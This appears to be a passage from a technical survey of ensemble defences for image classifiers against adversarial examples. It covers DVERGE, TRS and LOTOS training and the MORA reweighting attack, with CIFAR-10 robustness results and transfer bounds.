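DVERGE finds an approximate solution with ten steps of PGD with momentum. The distilled image still looks like a ship to a person, but member i's later layers receive almost the same input as they would for the cat, so the member usually outputs "cat". The image is therefore an adversarial example for member i, although the search matches features instead of raising the loss.

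The technique comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who used it to build training sets. They started from randomly chosen images and changed each one until its activations in a network's last hidden layer matched those of a target image, with no explicit limit on the pixel changes. When they used an ordinary network, the resulting images tended to look like the starting images. A new network trained on these images, with the targets' labels, still classified normal photographs well but had almost no robustness. The distilled images had evidently kept the targets' fragile features.

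DVERGE adds the limit on pixel changes. It also picks a new layer at random for every epoch (one pass through the training set), so that the members don't adapt to the features of one layer. The method relies on adversarial examples exploiting fragile features, but some may not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats "adversarial bugs", the blind spots of one particular set of weights, as a separate category. Such bugs should matter less for transfer, but a white-box attacker can still use them.

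### From an unbounded reward to a bounded loss

Suppose that member 1's distilled ship also makes member 2 answer "cat". The two members then share a weakness. Yang and colleagues measure the diversity of two members by how badly each predicts the target label on the other's distilled images:

$$d(f_i, f_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ L_{f_i}\big(x'_{j,l}(x, x_s),\, y\big) + L_{f_j}\big(x'_{i,l}(x, x_s),\, y\big) \Big]$$

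L is the cross-entropy loss, and the average is over random pairs of images and random layers. A high value means member 2 assigns little probability to "cat" when given member 1's distilled ship.

Adding this diversity to the training objective and maximising it has three problems. First, cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training could keep increasing diversity indefinitely and diverge. For example, cutting the probability of "cat" from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the loss from 6.9 to 13.8. Second, lowering the probability of "cat" doesn't make member 2 answer "ship", since "frog" would score just as well. Third, when both images belong to the same class, as in about one random pair in ten on CIFAR-10, the objective would reward member 2 for getting that class wrong.

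Yang and colleagues therefore train each member to give the source label instead:

$$\min_{f_i} \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{j \neq i} L_{f_i}\big(x'_{j,l}(x, x_s),\, y_s\big)$$

This loss is lowest, at zero, when the member is certain that the distilled ship is a ship. Minimizing it also produces the intended diversity. If member 2 gives "ship" a probability of 0.99, "cat" can have at most 0.01, so the loss for "cat" is at least 4.6. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) describes this training as a correction, in which one member learns to classify an image that exposes another's weakness.

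An earlier version also included the ordinary loss on clean images. Yang and colleagues dropped it because a member that correctly classifies a distilled image of a ship should also recognise the original, which differs from it by at most ε.

### One batch with three members

Training starts from three networks that already classify clean images well. For each batch, it then goes through these steps:

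1. Draw a batch of target images and a separate batch of source images.
2. Distil the source images against member 1, then against members 2 and 3, which gives three perturbed copies of every source image.
3. Update member 1 on the copies made against members 2 and 3, with the source labels.
4. Update member 2 on the copies made against 1 and 3, and member 3 on those made against 1 and 2.

Training then uses the updated members to make new copies for the next batch, so the perturbations change as the members do. In ensemble adversarial training, by contrast, one network trains on perturbations made with fixed networks.

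Training three members with DVERGE took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training of the same ensemble. Cai, Ning and colleagues, in *Ensemble-in-One* (2023), measured 13.5 hours for three members, 26.6 for five and 49.3 for eight. They describe the computation as growing with the square of the number of members, but their measured times grow more slowly. The number of distillations grows only in proportion to the number of members, while the number of pairs in the training loss rises from 6 with three members to 56 with eight.

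### Keeping fragile features

Adversarial training discourages reliance on fragile features because each network trains on perturbations computed against itself. DVERGE trains each member only on perturbations computed against the other members. If members 2 and 3 rely on different fragile features from member 1, member 1 can keep its own and still correctly classify the images distilled from them.

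DVERGE ensembles had a clean accuracy of 91.1% to 91.9%, compared with 93.9% to 94.4% for ordinary ensembles and 77.2% to 79.4% for adversarially trained ones.

The loss doesn't guarantee this outcome, because a member could also reduce its loss by relying on robust features, as an adversarially trained network does. One reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper asked for a comparison with plain adversarial training of an ensemble, and *TRS* describes DVERGE as essentially adversarial training for different members.

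### Results for three, five and eight members

To measure transfer between members, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 test images that every member classified correctly and attacked each member with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the successful adversarial examples fooled another member of the three-member DVERGE ensemble, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP.

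They then attacked the ensembles' combined output. The transfer attacks and scoring were the same as in the GAL comparison, with 30 perturbed versions of each image. The white-box attack was PGD with 50 steps and five random starts. The table gives accuracies averaged over three training runs, except in the column for matching surrogates, which were trained with the same defence as the target.

| Ensemble | Clean | Transfer from ordinary surrogates, ε = 0.03 | Transfer from matching surrogates, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
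|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 0% |
| ADP, 5 members | 93.2% | 0% | 1.6% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| ADP, 8 members | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 5 members | 91.9% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 47.7% | 5.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |

DVERGE also beat GAL at every ensemble size. With a perturbation of 0.01, GAL's white-box accuracy was 9.3%, 32.2% and 38.8% for the three sizes. Its accuracy under transfer fell as the ensemble grew, while DVERGE's did not. But training surrogates with DVERGE let an attacker remove about half of DVERGE's protection against transfer, and access to the ensemble's weights let an attacker remove nearly all of it at the usual perturbation budget.

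The attacks on DVERGE show none of the obvious faults of the attacks on ADP. At 0.03, transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates left the eight-member ADP ensemble's accuracy 2.5 points lower than the white-box attack did. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern at 0.02 and took it as a possible sign of gradient masking. White-box attacks on DVERGE always did more damage than transfer attacks, and raising the number of white-box steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Yu, Gao and Xu later lowered it further with a different attack in *MORA* (2022).

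*TRS* reported very similar white-box results for three members, with 37.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 and 10.5% at 0.02. Accuracy against one-step FGSM at 0.02 was much higher, at 63.8%. *TRS* attributes this gap to DVERGE protecting mainly along the gradient direction, which FGSM follows, while PGD can search other directions.

Cai and colleagues reprint DVERGE's main results as pairs, such as "53.2%/40.0%" for three members, where the first number is accuracy under transfer at 0.03 and the second is white-box accuracy at 0.01. The budgets match the original, but because they differ from each other, readers could easily think that accuracy falls only slightly when the attacker gains the weights. When both budgets are 0.03, the three-member averages are 51.0% under transfer and 2.2% white-box. The reprinted values come from a different table in Yang and colleagues' appendix and differ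 from the three-run averages by up to 2.6 points.

On harder datasets, DVERGE's advantage was less consistent. Cai and colleagues trained three-member ensembles and attacked them with fewer perturbed versions per image, at a budget of 0.031. On CIFAR-100, DVERGE kept 46.4% accuracy under transfer attacks, compared with 42.9% for GAL. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, DVERGE kept 13.1%, while a single network adversarially trained at a budget of 0.01 kept 31.4%. That network's clean accuracy was much lower, at 39.5% compared with 53.6% for DVERGE.

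### Low transfer without robustness

DVERGE reduced transfer between members and made the ensemble more robust, but the first result may not explain the second. Yang and colleagues report several cases in their appendix where one occurred without the other.

A larger distillation budget during training produces more damaging images. When Yang and colleagues distilled images against one ordinary network and tested them on another, the second network's average loss on the source label was 1.7 at a budget of 0.03 and 4.7 at 0.07. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 18% and under 1% for that label.

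A three-member DVERGE ensemble trained with a budget of 0.03 had low transfer between members, at 8% to 10%, but only 4.2% accuracy against outside surrogates at an attack budget of 0.03. Raising the training budget to 0.07 reduced transfer between members only modestly, to between 3% and 6%, but increased accuracy against the surrogates to 53.2%.

With five members and a training budget of 0.07, 79% of the adversarial examples made on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those made on the fourth fooled the second. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.07 still increased accuracy against outside surrogates from 57.2% to 66.5%, but it lowered white-box accuracy at 0.01 from 48.9% to 42.3%. Yang and colleagues left the cause of the unusual transfer between members for future work. They chose training budgets of 0.07 for three members and 0.05 for five and eight, partly by looking for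 the lowest transfer between members.

The choice of layer gave a similar result. Distilling only from deep layers produced lower transfer between members than distilling from shallow ones, but the ensembles were less robust:

| Layer used for distillation | Transfer from surrogates, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| End of first block | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| End of second block | 50.2% | 36.5% |
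| End of third block | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| Output layer | 37.3% | 33.5% |
| Random layer each epoch | 51.0% | 37.4% |

Yang and colleagues were surprised that using shallow layers in DVERGE made the individual members harder to fool with small perturbations. The training therefore did more than change where each member was weak.

Cai and colleagues provide stronger evidence that this kind of training makes individual networks more robust. They gave every layer of a ResNet-20 two interchangeable copies, so that each choice of copies formed a different path through the network. They trained the paths on one another's distilled images, as in DVERGE, and then kept only one path. That network had 88.3% clean accuracy and kept 75.4% under transfer attacks at 0.031, more than DVERGE's eight-member ensemble. It had no other members to outvote its mistakes, so diversity at the time of the attack can't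 explain the result.

When each path trained on images distilled against itself, which is a form of adversarial training, accuracy under transfer attacks was 70.3%. Training on images distilled against other paths raised accuracy by only about five points. This gap understates the difference between the two kinds of training, because two random paths share about half of their layers. Even so, much of the protection against outside surrogates seems to come from training on distilled images, whichever path they are distilled against, and DVERGE probably benefits in the same way.

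### Adding adversarial training

Yang and colleagues claimed better white-box accuracy than earlier diverse ensembles, but they called DVERGE's white-box robustness "still quite low". They considered this unsurprising, since the method moves the members' weaknesses apart without removing them. To protect against white-box attacks, they added a second loss term that trains each member on adversarial examples made against itself:

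$$\min_{f_i} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} L_{f_i}\big(x'_{j,l}(x, x_s),\, y_s\big) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{f_i}(x_s + \delta,\, y_s) \Big]$$

With λ set to 1, the combination compared with adversarial training alone as follows:

| Training | Members | Clean | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 3 | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
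| Adversarial | 5 | 78.6% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| Both | 3 | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |
| Both | 5 | 83.4% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 42.2% |
| Both | 8 | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

Combining DVERGE with adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points and accuracy against transferred attacks by about 2 to 3, but lowered white-box accuracy at the usual perturbation budget by 4 to 8 points. Yang and colleagues claimed only the gains in clean and transfer accuracy as improvements over adversarial training. They attributed the white-box loss to the members' limited capacity, because learning diverse fragile features left less of it for robust ones. The two methods also used different attacks during training, with plain adversarial training attacking the whole ensemble and the combination attacking each member separately.

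When DVERGE was combined with adversarial training, adding members made the ensemble weaker against white-box attacks at a perturbation budget of 0.03. The DVERGE term has two parts for each member of a three-member ensemble and seven for each member of an eight-member one, while the adversarial training term always has one. Larger ensembles therefore train more for diversity and less for robustness. Halving λ, the weight on the DVERGE term, for eight members restored some robustness at large budgets but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

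On its own, DVERGE outperforms adversarial training when the attacker is weak. Against transfer attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.01, the eight-member DVERGE ensemble kept 85.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.02 they were almost level, and at 0.03 adversarial training was ahead by ten points.

### Why more members helped

Increasing the ensemble from three members to eight raised DVERGE's accuracy under white-box attacks with a perturbation size of 0.01 by 19 points, and ADP's by only 3. Against attacks transferred from ordinary surrogate models at 0.03, DVERGE's accuracy rose by 14 points, while ADP's stayed at zero.

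An extra member is useful only if the perturbations that fool the others don't also fool it. ADP trains a new member to favour different wrong classes, but does not directly stop the same perturbations from fooling it. Because 60% to 70% of adversarial examples transfer between members, the new member is likely to fail along with the rest. Eight members also have only nine wrong classes to share. DVERGE trains each member directly on adversarial examples made against all the others.

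In the linear model of averaging, going from three to eight members multiplies the perturbation an attack needs by √(8/3), or 1.63, if the members' gradients are dense and perpendicular. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the factor is only 1.09. DVERGE's white-box results are close to the 1.63 figure. Three members kept 37.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, and interpolating between the measured budgets suggests that eight would keep the same accuracy at about 0.016. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the networks aren't linear and the two ensembles used different training budgets.

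Members of larger DVERGE ensembles also learn from more varied adversarial examples, which may make each member stronger on its own. Cai and colleagues saw this effect in their single networks. When they trained more paths together at each step, the one path they kept became more robust to transfer attacks but lost some clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues' experiments don't separate this effect from the benefit of averaging more members.

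## Misaligned gradients plus smoothness (TRS, 2021)

GAL makes the members' gradients point in different directions at the original image, but a many-step attack soon moves away from it. Transferability reduced smooth training (TRS) adds a second penalty to keep the gradients from changing quickly nearby, so that they still point in different directions where the attack ends. *TRS* also proves upper and lower bounds on transfer between two models, which the earlier proposals did not.

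### The two bounds

The bounds apply to two models, F and G, and an attacker who may add a perturbation of L2 norm at most ε to a picture. An attack transfers if both models classify the clean picture correctly and misclassify the perturbed one. Both models must be β-smooth, meaning that moving the picture by a distance t changes the gradient of either model's loss by at most βt. A linear loss has β = 0, and a large β allows a sharply curved loss surface.

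In plain words, the upper bound is that few perturbations fool both models if the models are accurate, their gradients are short and change slowly, and the two gradients never point in similar directions. In symbols, for an untargeted attack,

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean pictures, B is an upper limit on the length of their gradients, S̄ is the largest cosine between the two gradients at any picture, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong class on any clean picture. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

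To fool a model, a perturbation must raise the loss of the true class above the loss of some wrong class. If two models' loss gradients are perpendicular, no perturbation can point fully along both, so it has at most 71% of its possible effect on the true-class loss of at least one model. That model can be wrong only if its loss on the clean picture was already high, which is rare for an accurate model.

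Suppose that ξ_F and ξ_G are both 0.1, ℓ_min is 5, and B and ε are both 1. The bound then takes these values:

| β | Identical gradients | Perpendicular gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.7% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | no bound | 68% |

The lower bound covers the opposite case. If an attack on F nearly always works, both models are accurate, their gradients are nearly parallel and G is easier to fool than F, the attack must often transfer:

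$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F + \eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$$

Here α is the attack's failure rate on F, η_F and η_G are F's and G's error rates on clean pictures, and S̲ is the smallest cosine between their gradients. The term c_F is roughly the shortest distance that any picture must move along F's gradient before F misclassifies it, and c_G is the longest such distance for G. Both distances include an allowance for curvature.

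*TRS* summarises the right-hand side as C − k√(1 − S̲), with C and k positive, so transfer rises as the gradients align. But the formula makes C positive only when c_G is smaller than c_F, which requires G to be easier to fool on its hardest picture than F is on its easiest. Two identical models can't meet this condition, so the guaranteed minimum transfer between them is zero, even though every successful attack on one also fools the other.

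### Curvature along the attack

The two-pixel example used for GAL shows why β matters. Let the two members' losses rise by

$$L_1 = u + \beta uv, \qquad L_2 = v + \beta uv$$

where u and v are the changes to the pixels. At the original picture the gradients are perpendicular whatever β is, so a penalty on their cosine there can't tell a flat surface from a curved one.

Suppose an attacker raises L₁ as far as possible with a perturbation of length 0.1. With β = 10, L₁ rises by 0.130 and L₂ by 0.093, so most of the increase transfers. With β = 1, L₁ rises by 0.100 and L₂ by only 0.011.

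This protection depends on limiting the perturbation's length. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the attacker can change both pixels by the full amount, and both losses rise by 0.11 even with β = 1. The bounds in *TRS* assume a limit on length, but most of its experiments limit the change per pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a per-pixel limit of 0.01 allows a length of up to 0.55.

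### The loss and its inner search

For each pair of members, TRS adds two terms to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$\lambda_a \left|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_F, \nabla_x \ell_G)\right| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta} \Big( \|\nabla_{\hat x} \ell_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x} \ell_G\|_2 \Big)$$

The similarity term is lowest when two members' gradients are perpendicular. The smoothness term penalises the largest gradient magnitude near the image. Training averages both terms over all pairs of members.

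The maximisation uses six steps of PGD, each of size δ/3. These steps move the image to lengthen the two gradients, rather than to raise its loss as an attack would. Training then changes the weights to shorten the gradients at the resulting point. The radius δ grows steadily during training. An epoch of TRS on CIFAR-10 took 1,292 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 350 for DVERGE and 139 for GAL.

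The smoothness term penalises the length of the gradients rather than measuring β. Penalising it is meant to keep the weights small and so limit how fast the gradients can change. The greatest gradient length in a region is the loss's Lipschitz constant there, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance.

### White-box and transfer results

The researchers trained ensembles of three ResNet-20s. Their white-box attacks targeted the whole ensemble, and their transfer attacks came from ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight members. They scored transfer as in the DVERGE tests, but with 18 perturbed versions of each image instead of 30, made with 50-step PGD. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with 1,000-step PGD as the white-box attack:

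| Ensemble | Clean | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.02 | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | Transfer, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 91.6% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 11.3% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 35.7% | 8.8% | 49.8% | 14.4% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 50.2% | 14.5% | 65.8% | 45.5% |

TRS was the most robust of the four and the least accurate on clean images. Longer white-box attacks barely changed its accuracy, which 50 steps had already reduced to 50.5% and 15.1%. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size, reduced accuracy to an average of 48.8% at the smaller budget. Unlike the later MORA attack, none of these attacks adjusted the weight given to each member while running.

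On CIFAR-100, TRS kept 23.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD at ε = 0.01, about twice DVERGE's 11.3%. DVERGE did better under one-step FGSM at ε = 0.02, with 29.7% to TRS's 19.3%.

The paper reports no many-step white-box result on CIFAR-10 at the customary budget of 0.03, but at 0.02 TRS's accuracy was only about 15%. Adversarial training was far more robust at 0.02. An adversarially trained ensemble still correctly classified 76.1% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with about 17% for TRS alone. Adding the TRS penalty to adversarial training raised the 76.1% only to 76.6%, though the gain at 0.01 was larger, from 88.4% to 90.7%.

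TRS looks better against transfer attacks. Three attacks designed to transfer well left it with 45% to 50% accuracy at 0.05, about the same as in the standard test. However, the main transfer test used only ordinary surrogates. Surrogates trained with the target's own defence had removed much of the protection that GAL and DVERGE gave.

### Smoothness without diversity

To separate the two terms, the researchers trained ensembles with each term alone. These are some of the white-box accuracies:

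| Dataset and attack | Similarity only | Smoothness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.15 | 0.0% | 80.7% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.0% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 35.0% | 9.3% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 17.6% | 43.0% | 58.1% |

Against PGD, smoothness alone provided almost all of the robustness. The main text of *TRS* says smoothness contributed slightly more than diversity, which understates the difference. Diversity added 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, but this gain may not be reliable because the paper measures variation between runs of the attack, not between training runs. Diversity helped more against the Carlini–Wagner attack, adding 15 points. Its apparent benefit against FGSM is less trustworthy, because the ensemble trained with only the similarity loss did best against FGSM but failed completely against PGD at half the perturbation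 budget.

Ensembles were also more robust when training searched for steep points near each image and applied the smoothness penalty there. On MNIST, applying the penalty only at the image itself gave 30.2% accuracy under PGD at 0.15. Accuracy rose to 70.1% when the search took one step, 85.1% with six and 85.5% with twenty.

The paper doesn't test the smoothness term on a network trained alone, so it is unclear how much the ensemble itself contributed. Smaller gradients make any network harder to fool, whether or not it is part of an ensemble.

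### From a pair of members to the combined output

The upper bound is more useful for analysing joint attacks than its description suggests. Its proof doesn't depend on which model the attacker targeted, so the bound covers every perturbation of length up to ε, including one computed against both models together.

When three members vote, an attacker must fool at least two of them, so on pictures that all three classify correctly, the attacker's success rate is at most the sum of the three pairwise bounds. This guarantee does not hold when the ensemble averages probabilities, because one confidently wrong member can outweigh two correct ones.

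The same argument works for a single network if we replace the square root in the bound with 1, its value for identical gradients. Making two models' gradients perpendicular reduces the factor multiplying εB from 2 to 1.71, which extends the range of perturbations the bound covers by at most 17%, whereas halving the gradient length on a flat loss surface doubles that range. The ablations follow the same pattern.

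The bound guarantees almost nothing for real networks. If a member gives a wrong class 90% probability on just one clean picture, ℓ_min falls to about 0.1, and the denominator stays positive only for tiny perturbations. The paper doesn't calculate either bound for a trained network.

### When smoother members fail together

*LOTOS* reports an apparently opposite result, that making members smoother increases transfer between them. It controls smoothness by clipping each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. This limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Lowering the clipping value for three ResNet-18s made each network more robust but raised the transfer rate between them.

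They support this with an inequality. If both models' losses have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a perturbation of length ε can widen the gap between their average losses by at most 2Lε. A small L therefore forces the models to respond similarly to the same perturbed pictures. But both models could lose little accuracy, so the inequality doesn't prove that transfer rises, and the evidence for that is experimental.

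In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) reports that a single clipped ResNet-18 kept 41.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 22.2% for an ordinary one. Clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.1%. The clipped network also lacked batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations and can undo the clipping. With those layers, clipping raised robust accuracy only to 24.5%.

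The two papers measure transfer differently. *TRS* bounds the probability that both models fail, while *LOTOS* measures how often the second fails once the first has failed. Suppose an attack fools one member on 90 of 100 pictures before smoothing, and a second on 45 of those 90. After smoothing, it fools the first on 40 and the second on 30 of those 40. Smoothing has raised the rate in *LOTOS* from 50% to 75% but lowered the probability in *TRS* from 45% to 30%.

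They also use the word "smoothness" differently. A linear loss has β = 0 however steep it is, so a model can be perfectly smooth in the TRS bounds and still have a large Lipschitz constant. This matters less in training, because the TRS penalty reduces gradient magnitudes and so lowers the Lipschitz constant too.

Smoothness and diversity are in tension, although the results don't contradict each other. In the TRS bounds, smoothness can improve while the angle between the gradients stays fixed. But during training, tighter limits on the weights may push the members towards similar solutions, so the angle may shrink as the networks become smoother.

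### Separating the layers

The remedy in *LOTOS*, layer-wise orthogonalisation, makes corresponding layers in different members respond strongly to different inputs. Let A and B be the matrices of two such layers, and let v_A and v_B be the input directions, of length 1, that each stretches most. In its simplest form, the penalty is

$$\max(0, \|A v_B\| - m) + \max(0, \|B v_A\| - m)$$

The main experiments set m to 0.8. With that value and two layers of norm 1, the penalty is 0.4 if the layers are identical and zero if each scales the other's strongest direction by only 0.3.

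One direction per layer was enough, since using 15 changed the transfer rate by less than one point. Applying the penalty only to the first layer also worked, so members can have different architectures. Clipping more than doubled the training time of an ordinary ensemble, and the new penalty added about 6% to the training time with clipping.

The researchers attacked individual members to measure transfer, but they attacked the combined output only from outside surrogates. They don't state the budget, so these accuracies are comparable only with one another. For CIFAR-10 networks without batch normalisation, they were:

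| Training | One network | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Clipped | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | not applicable | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Clipping made each network stronger, but adding more clipped networks hardly helped. With LOTOS, going from three members to nine raised accuracy by 13 points. The gain from LOTOS was much smaller with batch normalisation, where ensembles of three kept 30.3% accuracy with ordinary members, 35.2% with clipped members and 36.3% with LOTOS. The paper's headline gain of six points compares LOTOS with ordinary members, and clipping alone accounts for 4.9 of those points.

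Adding LOTOS to TRS raised robust accuracy from 30.8% to 41.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.7%. In this experiment, TRS alone was barely better than ordinary training. The researchers used the default TRS settings without tuning them for the larger ResNet-18, and the high clean accuracy of TRS alone suggests that its penalty had little effect.

The choice of surrogate mattered more than any of these differences. The accuracies above average over attacks from ordinary and clipped surrogates. For three members without batch normalisation, the two kinds gave very different results:

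| Target | Ordinary surrogates | Clipped surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Clipped | 39.0% | 13.9% |
| LOTOS | 43.8% | 20.5% |

When the attacker also clipped the surrogate, clipping gave the ensemble almost no protection, and LOTOS was only seven points ahead of ordinary training. TRS also shrinks its members' gradients, so smooth surrogates might work similarly well against it.

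## The 2022 re-evaluation with a member-reweighting attack (MORA)

MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, is a white-box attack on an ensemble's combined output. Yu and colleagues designed it after finding that standard attacks, including AutoAttack, overestimated the robustness of ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS. An attack with a longer search had already broken ADP in 2020, so MORA matters mainly for the other three.

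The 2022 re-evaluation compared MORA with PGD, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and two newer attacks that had done well on single networks, Composite Adversarial Attacks and Adaptive Auto Attack. Composite Adversarial Attacks uses a genetic algorithm to pick a sequence of attacks from a large collection. Adaptive Auto Attack uses gradient directions to choose better starting points. MORA is a single attack with no such learning stage.

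### Confident members flatten the average

All four defences had reported their accuracy with averaged probabilities. Suppose again that there are only two classes, cat and dog, and that member i's margin m_i is its cat logit minus its dog logit. The member then gives "cat" the probability p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−m_i)). For M members, the gradient of the average probability P is

$$\nabla_x P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_x m_i$$

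The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking all the factors equally would not affect it. But a member with a margin of 5 gets about 146 times the weight of a member with a margin of 10, so the less confident member determines the sign at nearly every pixel.

This helps at first, because the less confident member is usually easier to fool. But the factor is the same at −5 as at 5, so that member can keep controlling the search after the attack has fooled it, and the attacker wastes further steps making it more wrong.

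Rounding makes the problem worse, as it did for ECOC. At margins of about 17 or more, the computed value of 1 − p is exactly zero.

AutoAttack's scale-independent loss divides one gap between logits by another. When an ensemble averages probabilities, the attack receives values that the softmax has already flattened, and the division can't undo the flattening. This is probably one reason AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of these ensembles.

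### Members that pull in opposite directions

The members' gradients can also point in opposing directions. Suppose lowering one pixel reduces member A's margin at a rate of 3 but raises member B's at a rate of 2.9. If both members have equal weight, the combined margin falls at a rate of 0.1, so PGD lowers the pixel. After a few more steps the rates might be 2.9 and 3, so PGD raises it again. The pixel moves back and forth, and neither member gets much closer to an error.

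Yu and colleagues describe gradient diversification as a general feature of ensemble defences, but that description fits GAL and TRS best. ADP and DVERGE have no gradient penalty, so their members' gradients may conflict only as a side effect.

### How MORA weights the members

MORA keeps the basic loop of PGD and changes how the members' gradients enter each step:

1. Start from a random point within the perturbation budget.
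2. Run every member on the current image and work out how much a small change in each member's margin would change the ensemble's margin. This is the member's weight.
3. Drop the members that the perturbation has already fooled, and add up the gradients of the rest according to their weights.
4. Move each pixel in the direction that this sum indicates, return it to the permitted range if necessary, and repeat with new weights.

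The attack also uses several improvements from earlier work, including momentum, a step-size schedule, a rescaled loss and attempts to push the input towards several wrong classes.

A two-class example with three members illustrates the weighting. Member A is confidently right, B is right but less confident, and C is already wrong. The shares in the table assume that the members' margin gradients have equal length.

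| Member | Margin | Probability of cat | p(1 − p) | Share in the plain average | Share after dropping C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| B | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 26.9% | 98.2% |
| C | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 72.6% | 0% |

The average probability of "cat" is 0.67, so the ensemble is still correct. An ordinary attack on the average gives nearly three quarters of the weight to C, although attacking C further would gain almost nothing. At any pixel where B and C disagree, the step will usually go in C's direction.

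Once C has dropped out, B determines how almost every pixel changes. Where A and B conflict over a pixel, the weighting makes the attack follow B at every step. The ensemble switches to "dog" when B's margin falls just below zero, at about −0.03. The attacker never has to fool A, which remains as confident as before.

The gradient of the average already contains the factors p(1 − p) by the chain rule, so calculating them separately would change nothing by itself. The benefit in this example comes from removing C. In the full attack, rescaling the loss should also help, because it keeps confident members' gradients from being rounded to zero.

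### Results at a budget of 0.01

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10, averaged probabilities and a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the customary one. Yu and colleagues list a "nominal" accuracy for each ensemble next to the accuracy under attack:

| Ensemble | Nominal | MORA |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 29.1% | 0.3% |
| GAL, 8 members | 56.3% | 27.4% |
| TRS, 3 members | 19.7% | 7.6% |

The nominal figures are an unreliable baseline. In one caption, Yu and colleagues describe nominal accuracy as self-reported, but Kariyappa and Qureshi had published no white-box result for GAL. For ADP, the nominal 29.1% lies between the 48.4% in the original paper and the 9.3% that Yang and colleagues measured for their own version.

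For GAL, AutoAttack is a better comparison. It reduced the eight-member ensemble's accuracy to 37.5%, close to the 38.8% that Yang and colleagues had reported for their ensemble under 50-step PGD. MORA lowered accuracy by another ten points. AutoAttack's extra steps had gained very little over ordinary PGD, which suggests that the problem was the direction of the steps and that taking more of them could not fix it.

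The TRS result is weaker evidence about the original defence, because Yu and colleagues trained their own TRS ensembles, which reached only about 70% clean accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the original. The original also kept 50.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD at this budget. MORA accounts for about 12 points of the gap between 50.5% and 7.6%, and the rest was there before the attack ran.

DVERGE held up best. The PGD results in this table are Yang and colleagues' three-run averages:

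| DVERGE members | 50-step PGD | MORA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.4% | 25.3% |
| 5 | 47.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 56.5% | 55.6% |

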